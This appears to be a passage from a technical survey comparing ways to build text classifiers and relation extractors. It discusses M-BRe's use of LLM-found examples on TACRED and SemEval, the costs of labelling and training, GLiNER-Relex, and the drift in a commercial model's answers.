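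A model can write examples of any class on request, however rare the class is in real text, but the examples reflect that model's interpretation of the label. If it interprets "Incitement to Violence" literally, as Jev did, the small model trained on its examples will learn the literal meaning. Written examples can therefore help with rarity, but not with unstated conventions unless someone supplies the rules.

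Li, Dai and Li (2025), in *M-BRe*, took the second route. They gave Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters 4,401 unlabelled sentences and had them look for examples of relations. Asking about all of TACRED's 42 labels at once gave poor results, and asking a separate yes/no question for each label was slow. Their method combines the two:

1. A program splits the 42 labels into seven groups, keeping similar relations apart, so that the choices within a group are easy to distinguish.
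2. For each sentence and pair of entities, the model picks one relation from every group, which gives seven candidates.
3. The model answers a yes/no question about each candidate, with three right and four wrong examples in the prompt.
4. If every answer is no, the sentence becomes an example of no_relation. If several are yes, the program keeps those that the model gave with a confidence of at least 0.99.

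This takes 14 questions per sentence instead of 42, and about a third as many tokens. They then trained KnowPrompt, a classifier built on RoBERTa, on hand-labelled examples, both alone and together with the examples that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had found. The table gives KnowPrompt's micro-F1, out of 100.

| Hand-labelled examples per label | TACRED, hand-labelled only | TACRED, with found examples | SemEval, hand-labelled only | SemEval, with found examples |
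|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 22.1 | 30.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 |

The found examples helped most when there were few hand-labelled ones. On their own, they gave a score of 17.5 on TACRED, lower than the score from eight hand-labelled examples per label. The best combination in the table reached 30, while GPT-5.4 scored 53 given only a list of labels. A large commercial model is therefore the better choice for anyone who can send it the text, but this method may suit someone who must run a small model on private text.

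The paper concludes that adding the found examples always helped, but its results include exceptions. With eight hand-labelled examples per label, KnowPrompt scored 61.4 on SemEval, and its score dropped to 45.2 when it was also given the examples that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 found by searching with four groups of labels.

The method is especially limited for rare classes. Some relations were far more common than others in the sentences, so the examples were imbalanced too. With the settings in the table, the most common TACRED relation got 146 times as many examples as the rarest relation that got any, and six relations got none. Searching can't produce examples that the text doesn't contain. The same limit would apply to MADE's rarest codes.

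The other weakness is noise. One sentence reports that the singer Aaliyah died in a plane crash in the Bahamas, and the method gave the two names three relations: origin, city of death and country of death. The paper presents this as a case where several relations are plausible, but only country of death is right.

The order of training made a large difference when they fine-tuned the Qwen models themselves. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 24.4 without training and 64.7 after training on eight hand-labelled examples per label. Training on the found examples first and the hand-labelled ones second raised this to 69.1. The reverse order gave 55.7, worse than the hand-labelled examples alone, presumably because the noisy examples then had the last word. (A caption in the paper swaps the two orders, but the text is clear.)

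### Labels, computing and upkeep

The options differ in how much labelled data they need and how much work it takes to change the label set. The first five rows take these amounts from the 500-label experiment.

| Option | Labels needed | Computing | When someone adds or redefines a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | $0.05 per 1,000 items with Jev | Edit the prompt |
| Calibration | 100 to 400 | A few cents | Edit the prompt and refit with examples of the new label |
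| Optimised questions | 876 to 1,500 | $1.66 and 11 minutes | Run the search again with new examples |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 876 to 1,500 | 0.37 GPU-hours | Add an output and retrain |
| LoRA on a 27B model | 876 to 1,500 | 1.03 GPU-hours, then a large GPU to run it | Retrain with new examples |
| Extraction-tuned model with guidelines | None for the new labels | One training run, shared by many tasks | Write a new guideline |

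Labeling the data usually takes longer than training the model. If an annotator needs a minute per item, 876 to 1,500 labels take 15 to 25 hours, while LoRA training takes one hour. Labeling would take longer for tasks that require expertise, such as coding device reports.

If a change merges two labels, as *Re-TACRED* does with members and subsidiaries, a program can relabel the old training examples. But when the change broadens a label, as *Re-TACRED* does with headquarters, someone has to reread the old no_relation examples that mention a company and a place, because some of them now fit the broader label.

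Some small models take the label names as input, so a user can add a label by typing its name instead of retraining the model. *GLiNER-Relex* (Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that processes the names of the relations together with the text and turns each name into a list of numbers. It does the same for every ordered pair of entities that it finds in the text, so five entities make 20 pairs. To score a relation for a pair, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which is called a dot product. The paper reports results competitive with specialised models and GPT-5 mini on four benchmarks. But the label names share the input with the text, so a thousand label names would leave much less room for the text.

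The underlying model may change even if the labels don't. Jev is a commercial service that its maker can update at any time. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent it the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 answers changed without any update, and Jev had given nearly all of those with low confidence. The optimised questions carried over fairly well to other typed decision models once Šuppa and Kopčan had refitted the logistic regression. The questions closed 77% of the gap for Cloudflare's Clef and 74% for Microsoft's model, but only 43% for OpenAI's. A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer who moves to a newer model has to train again, but can reuse the old labelled examples.
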